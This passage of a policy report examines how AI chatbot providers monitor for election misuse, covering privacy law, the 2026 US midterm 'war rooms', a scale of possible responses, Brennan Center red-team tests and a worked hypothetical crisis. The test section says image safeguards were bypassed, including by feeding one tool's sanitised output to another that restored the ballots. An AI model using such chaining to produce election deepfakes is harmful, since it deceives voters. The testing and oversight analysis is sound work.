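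A chatbot provider would have much more to hand over, because its records can show what people asked about the march as well as their interest in it. In 2025, US investigators obtained a search warrant for a ChatGPT user's records in a child-abuse case. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests, but the totals don't show how many concerned political activity.

Safety monitoring can make a government's demand for user data more damaging. Without it, a government that wanted to identify everyone who had asked about a protest would need the provider to search its records. A safety run may already have grouped those people into a titled cluster linked to their accounts. Tamkin and colleagues consulted civil-society experts, who raised government access to data as an important consideration. A provider can reduce the risk by deleting the links between clusters and accounts when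 staff close a review, and by never storing a label such as "opposition supporter" with an account.

### When users fall silent

People may also avoid sensitive subjects because they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia found that views of articles on terrorism-related topics dropped suddenly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. The effect could be stronger with chatbots, because someone who asks whether it is safe to attend a march has to put their plans into words, while those Wikipedia readers only had to open a page. However, the watcher would usually be a company and not an intelligence agency.

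There was little sign during the US midterms that monitoring deterred people from using AI. Anthropic reported that more people used Claude during them than during any previous US election. But that figure leaves out people who stayed away, and users in a country that jails protesters have more reason to be cautious.

Self-censorship would also distort the monitoring. If frightened users stopped asking about politics, the provider would see fewer political conversations and might lower its baseline. A larger share of the remaining conversations would come from people who weren't afraid, including government supporters and propagandists.

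Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find Clio invasive, and they respond by being open about what it does. This openness may put off some users who would otherwise never have thought about monitoring. But many more would probably leave if a journalist exposed a provider's secret monitoring during a protest wave.

### European law and retention

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data that reveal political opinions as a special category, along with data on health and religion. A company may process such data only under certain exceptions, including explicit consent, information that the person has clearly made public, and reasons of substantial public interest set out in law. The exceptions don't include "legitimate interests", a legal ground that businesses often rely on for security monitoring.

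A request for help persuading a neighbour to vote Green probably reveals a political opinion, while a question about polling hours does not. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the special rules for sensitive data, such as political opinions, can apply to a whole set of data collected together if it contains even one sensitive item. Any large sample of election conversations would contain many. A provider therefore has a legal as well as an ethical reason to build classifiers that detect conduct, such as forging a ballot notice, instead of recording which side a user supports. But it can't always avoid recording political opinions, because investigators who suspect fake grassroots support need to know whom the messages favour.

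The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, but it does apply to the process of anonymizing data. Anthropic assesses the clusters it shares against draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which require that nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual. The company also assumes an attacker modelled on the UK regulator's "motivated intruder", a competent person who uses any public source. Staff can trace safety results to accounts by design, so these results don't meet the conditions and the GDPR applies to them in full.

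The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Investigators who learn of an operation a week after the vote need old conversations, while protesters are safer if theirs are deleted. In 2025 Anthropic's published policy allowed it to keep conversations flagged as violations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A reporter wrongly flagged for work on fake ballots could therefore have their records kept longer than a reporter who was never flagged.

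A court can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had to keep saving new ones until September. The dependable protection is to avoid creating a sensitive record. For most baselines, a provider could delete the text within weeks and keep only the hourly totals.

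### Is the monitoring worth its cost?

Tamkin and colleagues argue that some abuse, like that of the search-engine spammers, is visible only across many accounts. They add that a system like Clio spares staff from reading large numbers of private and sometimes distressing conversations. This is better for privacy than manual review. But without such a tool, a provider could not have examined a million conversations, so for most users the fair comparison is with no review. The benefit for detecting abuse is also better documented for spam than for politics, because the published account of the 2024 election run reports no covert political network.

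Civil-liberties advocates object more broadly that a system for finding people by what they say about politics is dangerous whoever builds it. A new owner, a new government or a court order could turn it against the users it was meant to protect. Anthropic's answer is restricted access, limited data collection and public disclosure. Not collecting the data at all would protect users more reliably, because these measures work only as long as the company maintains them and a government can override them.

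Protesters could also be harmed if providers stopped inspecting accounts. A provider that never opened an account could not have banned the Chinese security bodies that monitored activists abroad, or the subscriber in Mali who built a phone-tracking system. In both cases, the evidence was what a few accounts were doing, such as compiling daily briefings on dissidents or removing a court-order requirement from surveillance software, so the provider did not need to sort ordinary voters' conversations by political content. Classifiers could check every conversation for such conduct, while staff opened only the flagged accounts. The safety version of Clio could then run on those accounts and others closely linked to them, instead of on everyone who mentioned an election.

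## Responding to an alert in an election or an unannounced crisis

After opening a flagged account, staff often have to decide what to do about it before they know who is behind it. For the 2026 US midterms, OpenAI and Anthropic both set up election "war rooms" to watch for and respond to misuse.

### The operations centres of November 2026

OpenAI's war room, officially called the Election Operations Center, brought several of the company's teams together to respond to problems and enforce the rules. WPXI, citing Politico, reported that it would stay active until officials had counted all the votes, which can take weeks in close races. *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reported that the center also aimed to stop OpenAI's models from acting in a "rogue" way, so it was watching the models as well as their users. Its public spokesman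 was Josh Lawson, previously head of electoral risk at Meta and chief state elections counsel for North Carolina (Stanford Law School, *Josh Lawson*).

Less is known about Anthropic's war room. *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息* (陈, 2026), a one-paragraph report for the Chinese news outlet The Paper, described the OpenAI and Anthropic war rooms as the first in either company's history. The claim that both teams worked around the clock comes from *Дипфейки и кибератаки* (Life.ru, 2026), which summarises a New York Times article. Life.ru is a Russian site that receives money from Russia's digital ministry. Neither WPXI nor The Paper gave staff numbers.

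OpenAI's known contacts with election officials before the vote mostly concerned hacking. It offered voting-machine makers and state election authorities free access to models for cyber defence, and worked with the national associations of secretaries of state and election directors to brief state officials. It shares information about influence operations after an investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the company told the relevant authorities about both operations it disclosed in October.

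A month after the vote, Anthropic reported that misuse of its service had remained rare, though this is the company's own assessment. OpenAI last updated its account of its election safeguards on 20 October, too early to include any results.

Neither centre is publicly known to have used query volume. OpenAI wrote that its teams look for "misuse patterns" but didn't specify what they measure. In April, Anthropic described its defences as classifiers and a threat intelligence team. It did measure the share of conversations about elections, but it expected that share to grow before the vote, so growth alone would have been a poor reason to investigate.

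The independent evidence mostly concerns other questions. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates, which are faults in the answers rather than misuse by the people asking. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, which covers social media, found that thousands of accounts presented power cuts and machine errors at polling places as deliberate sabotage. These rumours faded after President Trump told reporters he was willing to accept the results, and they didn't lead to disruptive protests. His statement may have done much to calm the situation, so the quiet aftermath is weak evidence that the AI companies' war rooms worked.

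### The scale of responses

A provider can respond to an alert in at least six ways, listed here from the mildest to the strongest:

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | A rise that the news may explain | Any misuse continues | Start a review at any time |
| Read a sample of conversations | A flag or cluster that the news doesn't explain | Staff read private conversations | Delete the notes; staff still know what they read |
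| Add friction or rate limits | Several signs of misuse | Slower service, perhaps in an emergency | Let the limit expire after a few hours |
| Restrict one kind of output | Evidence that the output is harmful, whoever requests it | Legitimate users can't get it either | Lift the restriction |
| Suspend accounts | Strong evidence about each account | Users lose access, perhaps until after the vote | Restore the account; the lost time is gone |
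| Tell other platforms or authorities | Confirmed findings and a trustworthy recipient | Someone else may ban, investigate or arrest an innocent person | Send a correction; the information can't be recalled |

Some mild responses are harder to undo than stronger ones. A provider can lift a rate limit at any time, but if a reviewer reads an account's conversations and learns an exile's real name, the provider can't reverse that disclosure. When time is short and the evidence is incomplete, it may therefore be better to slow an account for three hours than to open all its conversations.

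Rate limits do little to stop operators who request text in batches, like the one in Kenya who got 50 tweets from one request. Limiting the number of posts per answer would hinder them much more, and would hardly affect someone writing a single letter to a newspaper.

A provider can suspend an account without knowing who operates it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes banning accounts as separate from attribution, which its investigators make where the evidence allows. OpenAI banned two groups of accounts "likely originating from China" for supporting "apparent" influence operations. In both cases, the accounts' behavior mattered more than proof of who employed their users. A provider should have much better evidence before telling a government that a named person works for a foreign intelligence service, because the provider can't control what the government does next.

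Suspension also shows operators that the provider has noticed them. They may move to another model, and investigators can then no longer track the rest of the network. Waiting a day could help investigators find more accounts, but on the night before a vote, the operation may do the most harm during that wait.

In an undated description of its election work, Anthropic says it has changed the instructions that Claude.ai gives the model, audited how developers use its API and, "in some extreme cases", suspended accounts. Changing the instructions affects everyone who uses the app, so it works best when many people are making the same harmful request or getting the same wrong answer.

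### Limits set in advance

Providers can also restrict an output before anyone misuses it. By 20 October, ChatGPT was producing cartoon-style illustrations when users asked for images that showed election interference or might discourage voting. WPXI gives the example of long queues at a polling place. A realistic photograph of those queues could persuade people to stay at home, but few would mistake a cartoon for evidence of real queues.

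This limit doesn't require OpenAI to work out who is asking, suspend accounts or have employees read conversations. A propagandist and a civics teacher both get a cartoon. The software still has to recognise what the picture would show, and it may miss a request for "a long queue outside a school in November" that doesn't mention a vote.

Giving users cartoons instead of realistic voting scenes does little harm when a request is legitimate, so the limit is worthwhile even if misuse is very rare. Suppose a deceptive photograph does 1,000 times as much harm as giving a legitimate user a cartoon. The limit is then worthwhile if more than about 0.1% of requests are deceptive, and 20 deceptive requests in 10,000, or 0.2%, would exceed that threshold. The same evidence would not come close to justifying suspending all 10,000 users.

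When Anthropic described its earlier election work, Claude could produce only text, which was a broader limit of this kind. It could not make a deepfake, but it could still write prompts for image generators, as it did for the operator in Bangladesh.

Labels are a weaker measure that can help after an image has spread. OpenAI adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to images from ChatGPT and its API, and has previewed a public tool that checks for it. If a fake photograph of a burning ballot box appeared during a count, investigators who found a match would know to search OpenAI's records. A negative result wouldn't prove that the picture was real, since another company's model could have made it.

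### What the Brennan Center found

The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested safeguards in popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated some tests in October. Ahmed (2026), one of the testers, describes the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

Safeguards on text worked well. Researchers took false claims from election deniers' biographies and social media feeds and put them to six chatbots. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, although they made some factual errors. Claude, for example, rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly stated that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

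Safeguards on images, video and audio did much worse. Every tool tested produced convincing fakes. They included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive that never happened, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The failures took several forms:

- Protection varied within one product. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a "fictional" watermark and refused to remove it, while the faster version removed it on request.
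- Some protections got weaker over time. By October Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though with some garbled text.
- One company's tool could undo another's limit. Asked for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary post. The researchers uploaded the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back.

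The Runway case is also a problem for anyone relying on usage data, because Runway's records would contain a request that its safeguard had apparently handled, and Google's would contain a small edit to an uploaded picture. The same method may work with OpenAI's cartoons if another company's model will redraw them as photographs.

By October, neither of OpenAI's two versions produced a realistic image of the memo. The faster one now drew it as a cartoon, and the slower one refused. Ahmed reports that ChatGPT consistently responded to election fraud prompts with cartoons in that round, after occasionally producing realistic fakes in the first.

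The tests are good evidence of what the tools would make when asked. They don't measure how often real users made such requests, or whether the companies' monitoring would have found those users. For example, a provider might have let the researchers create a fake memo and then flagged their account an hour later.

### Unscheduled events

A provider can set many limits before a midterm election because it knows what people are likely to ask for. In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude's responses to misinformation every day during the US election period. A provider can't write such tests in advance for an unexpected riot.

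President Emmanuel Macron dissolved France's National Assembly on 9 June 2024, and the first round of the snap election took place three weeks later, on 30 June. Claude's training data predated the announcement, so Anthropic put clearer notices about the cutoff date in the model's instructions and in the election banner that users saw. This was a response to bad answers, not to misuse, but bad answers also affect monitoring for misuse. When confused users send a surge of follow-up questions, staff have to spend time finding out why traffic has risen.

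Web search makes this less of a problem now. In tests Anthropic published in April 2026, two of its models searched the web when answering 92% and 95% of more than 600 questions about the midterms. But the midterms had a known date and plenty of reliable sources. In the first hours of a coup, a search may return little except rumours and statements from whoever controls the television station.

The same lack of knowledge affects monitoring. A classifier may not recognise the name of a militia founded last month, or may misclassify a new protest slogan as a threat. Staff who speak the language could correct these errors, but there may be only one on duty. That person could check 96 conversations in an eight-hour shift, at five minutes each.

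The published cases from 2025 and 2026 reveal more about operators than about how providers respond in the first hours of a crisis. In October, for example, OpenAI disclosed the Russian group that had exploited Bolivia's protests in May. Such a report can help a provider recognise similar behaviour, but it doesn't show how quickly staff noticed the unrest or what they did during it.

### A worked crisis

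The following case and its numbers are hypothetical. At 18:00 on a weekday, police fire on a student march in a small country. The provider normally receives 500 conversations an hour in the country's language at that time of day.

| Time | What the provider finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | 4,000 conversations in the past hour, eight times the usual number | Rules out a technical cause, checks the news and web searches, stops updating the baseline and calls a translator |
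| 20:00 | Clusters about curfews, hospitals and a disputed video, and one of 240 requests from 40 accounts for eyewitness statements | Compares the 40 accounts with other users of the language |
| 21:00 | 36 of the 40 accounts used the same long instruction | Searches for the instruction online, limits the 40 accounts to one statement per answer, and has the translator read a sample |
| 22:00 | Evidence that clears the accounts or justifies action | Lifts the limit or suspends accounts |
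| Next morning | Appeals and any published copies of the statements | Has a second reviewer check each decision |

At 19:00 the provider has no reason to suspect misuse, because people have just heard gunfire and searches for the name of the square have risen too. The provider should keep watching and tell the model about the unrest, as Anthropic told Claude about its cutoff in 2024, so that the model searches for current information instead of describing a calm city.

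At 20:00 the provider compares the 40 accounts with everyone else and finds that their two suspicious features, recent creation and VPN use, are nearly as common among other accounts. Users opened 26 of the 40 (65%) that day, but 60% of all accounts using the language that evening are new. Thirty (75%) use a VPN, but so do 70% of the others, because the government has blocked social media. The shared instruction does distinguish the group, since almost nobody else used it.

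Reading all 240 conversations would take the translator 20 hours, so the translator reads 12 chosen at random, which takes one hour. If a quarter of the 240 conversations contain clear evidence of deception, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 12 does.

The provider would clear the accounts if it found that a legal aid group had posted the instruction at 18:40 to help witnesses organise their statements. The conversations would fit that explanation if each user described one place and one period, supplied the details and asked for help with spelling. Some might also ask how to find a missing brother. The provider should then lift the limit and delete the link between the cluster and the accounts, because that link is a list of people who may testify against the police.

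The provider would have grounds to act if the instruction supplied names, ages and jobs for invented witnesses, asked for ten statements at a time and assigned parts of one numbered list to different accounts. A novelist inventing witnesses would have little reason to divide them among 36 accounts. The case for acting would be stronger if the statements then appeared on social media as real testimony.

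Suppose the provider estimates from experience that a cluster like this has a 10% chance of being an operation, or odds of 1 to 9. It can't find the instruction anywhere online, which is six times as common with operations as with innocent groups, so the odds rise to 2 to 3, or 40%. That justifies a temporary limit but not a ban. The numbered list of invented witnesses is 30 times as common in operations, which raises the odds to 20 to 1, or about 95%, above the 80% threshold for a ban in the earlier example.

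Even then, the provider should suspend only the 36 accounts. The users of the other four wrote their own requests and may be real witnesses whom the software placed in the same cluster. If the translator still can't tell at 22:00, the provider can extend the limit until morning, since a genuine witness usually needs only one statement.

To get the false statements removed, the provider could send social media companies the text and links to the posts, without naming its users. It should be very reluctant to tell the country's police. They did the shooting, and if the provider had misjudged the accounts, it would be giving the police a list of witnesses.

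### Records for an outside auditor

Someone outside the company could check a decision like this, or Anthropic's statement that misuse remained rare, only with records that the provider made at the time:

| Record | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Hourly counts, with the baseline and alarm limit then in force | Whether the provider changed the limits afterwards |
| Every alert, including those that staff dismissed | How many were correct, and how many staff wrongly ignored |
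| The first lead in each case | Whether query volume has led to any discoveries |
| The versions of the rules, model and classifier in use | Whether the conduct broke the rules that applied that day |
| A log of who opened which conversations, and why | Whether staff read more than they needed |
| The evidence for and against misuse at the time of the decision | Whether it justified the response |
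| The start and end of each restriction, and any appeal | How long legitimate users lost access |
| Information sent to other companies or governments | Whether the provider identified people unnecessarily |

The auditor would also need a random sample of conversations that raised no alert, because the alert log doesn't include misuse the provider missed. These records could endanger users, so the provider should replace account details with random codes, store the key linking codes to accounts separately, and set a date for deleting the records and the key.

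The auditor should choose which suspensions to review so that the check is fair. If the auditor examined 60 at random and found no mistakes, up to about 5% of all suspensions could still be wrong. A provider that suspended only a few dozen accounts during an election could let the auditor examine every one.
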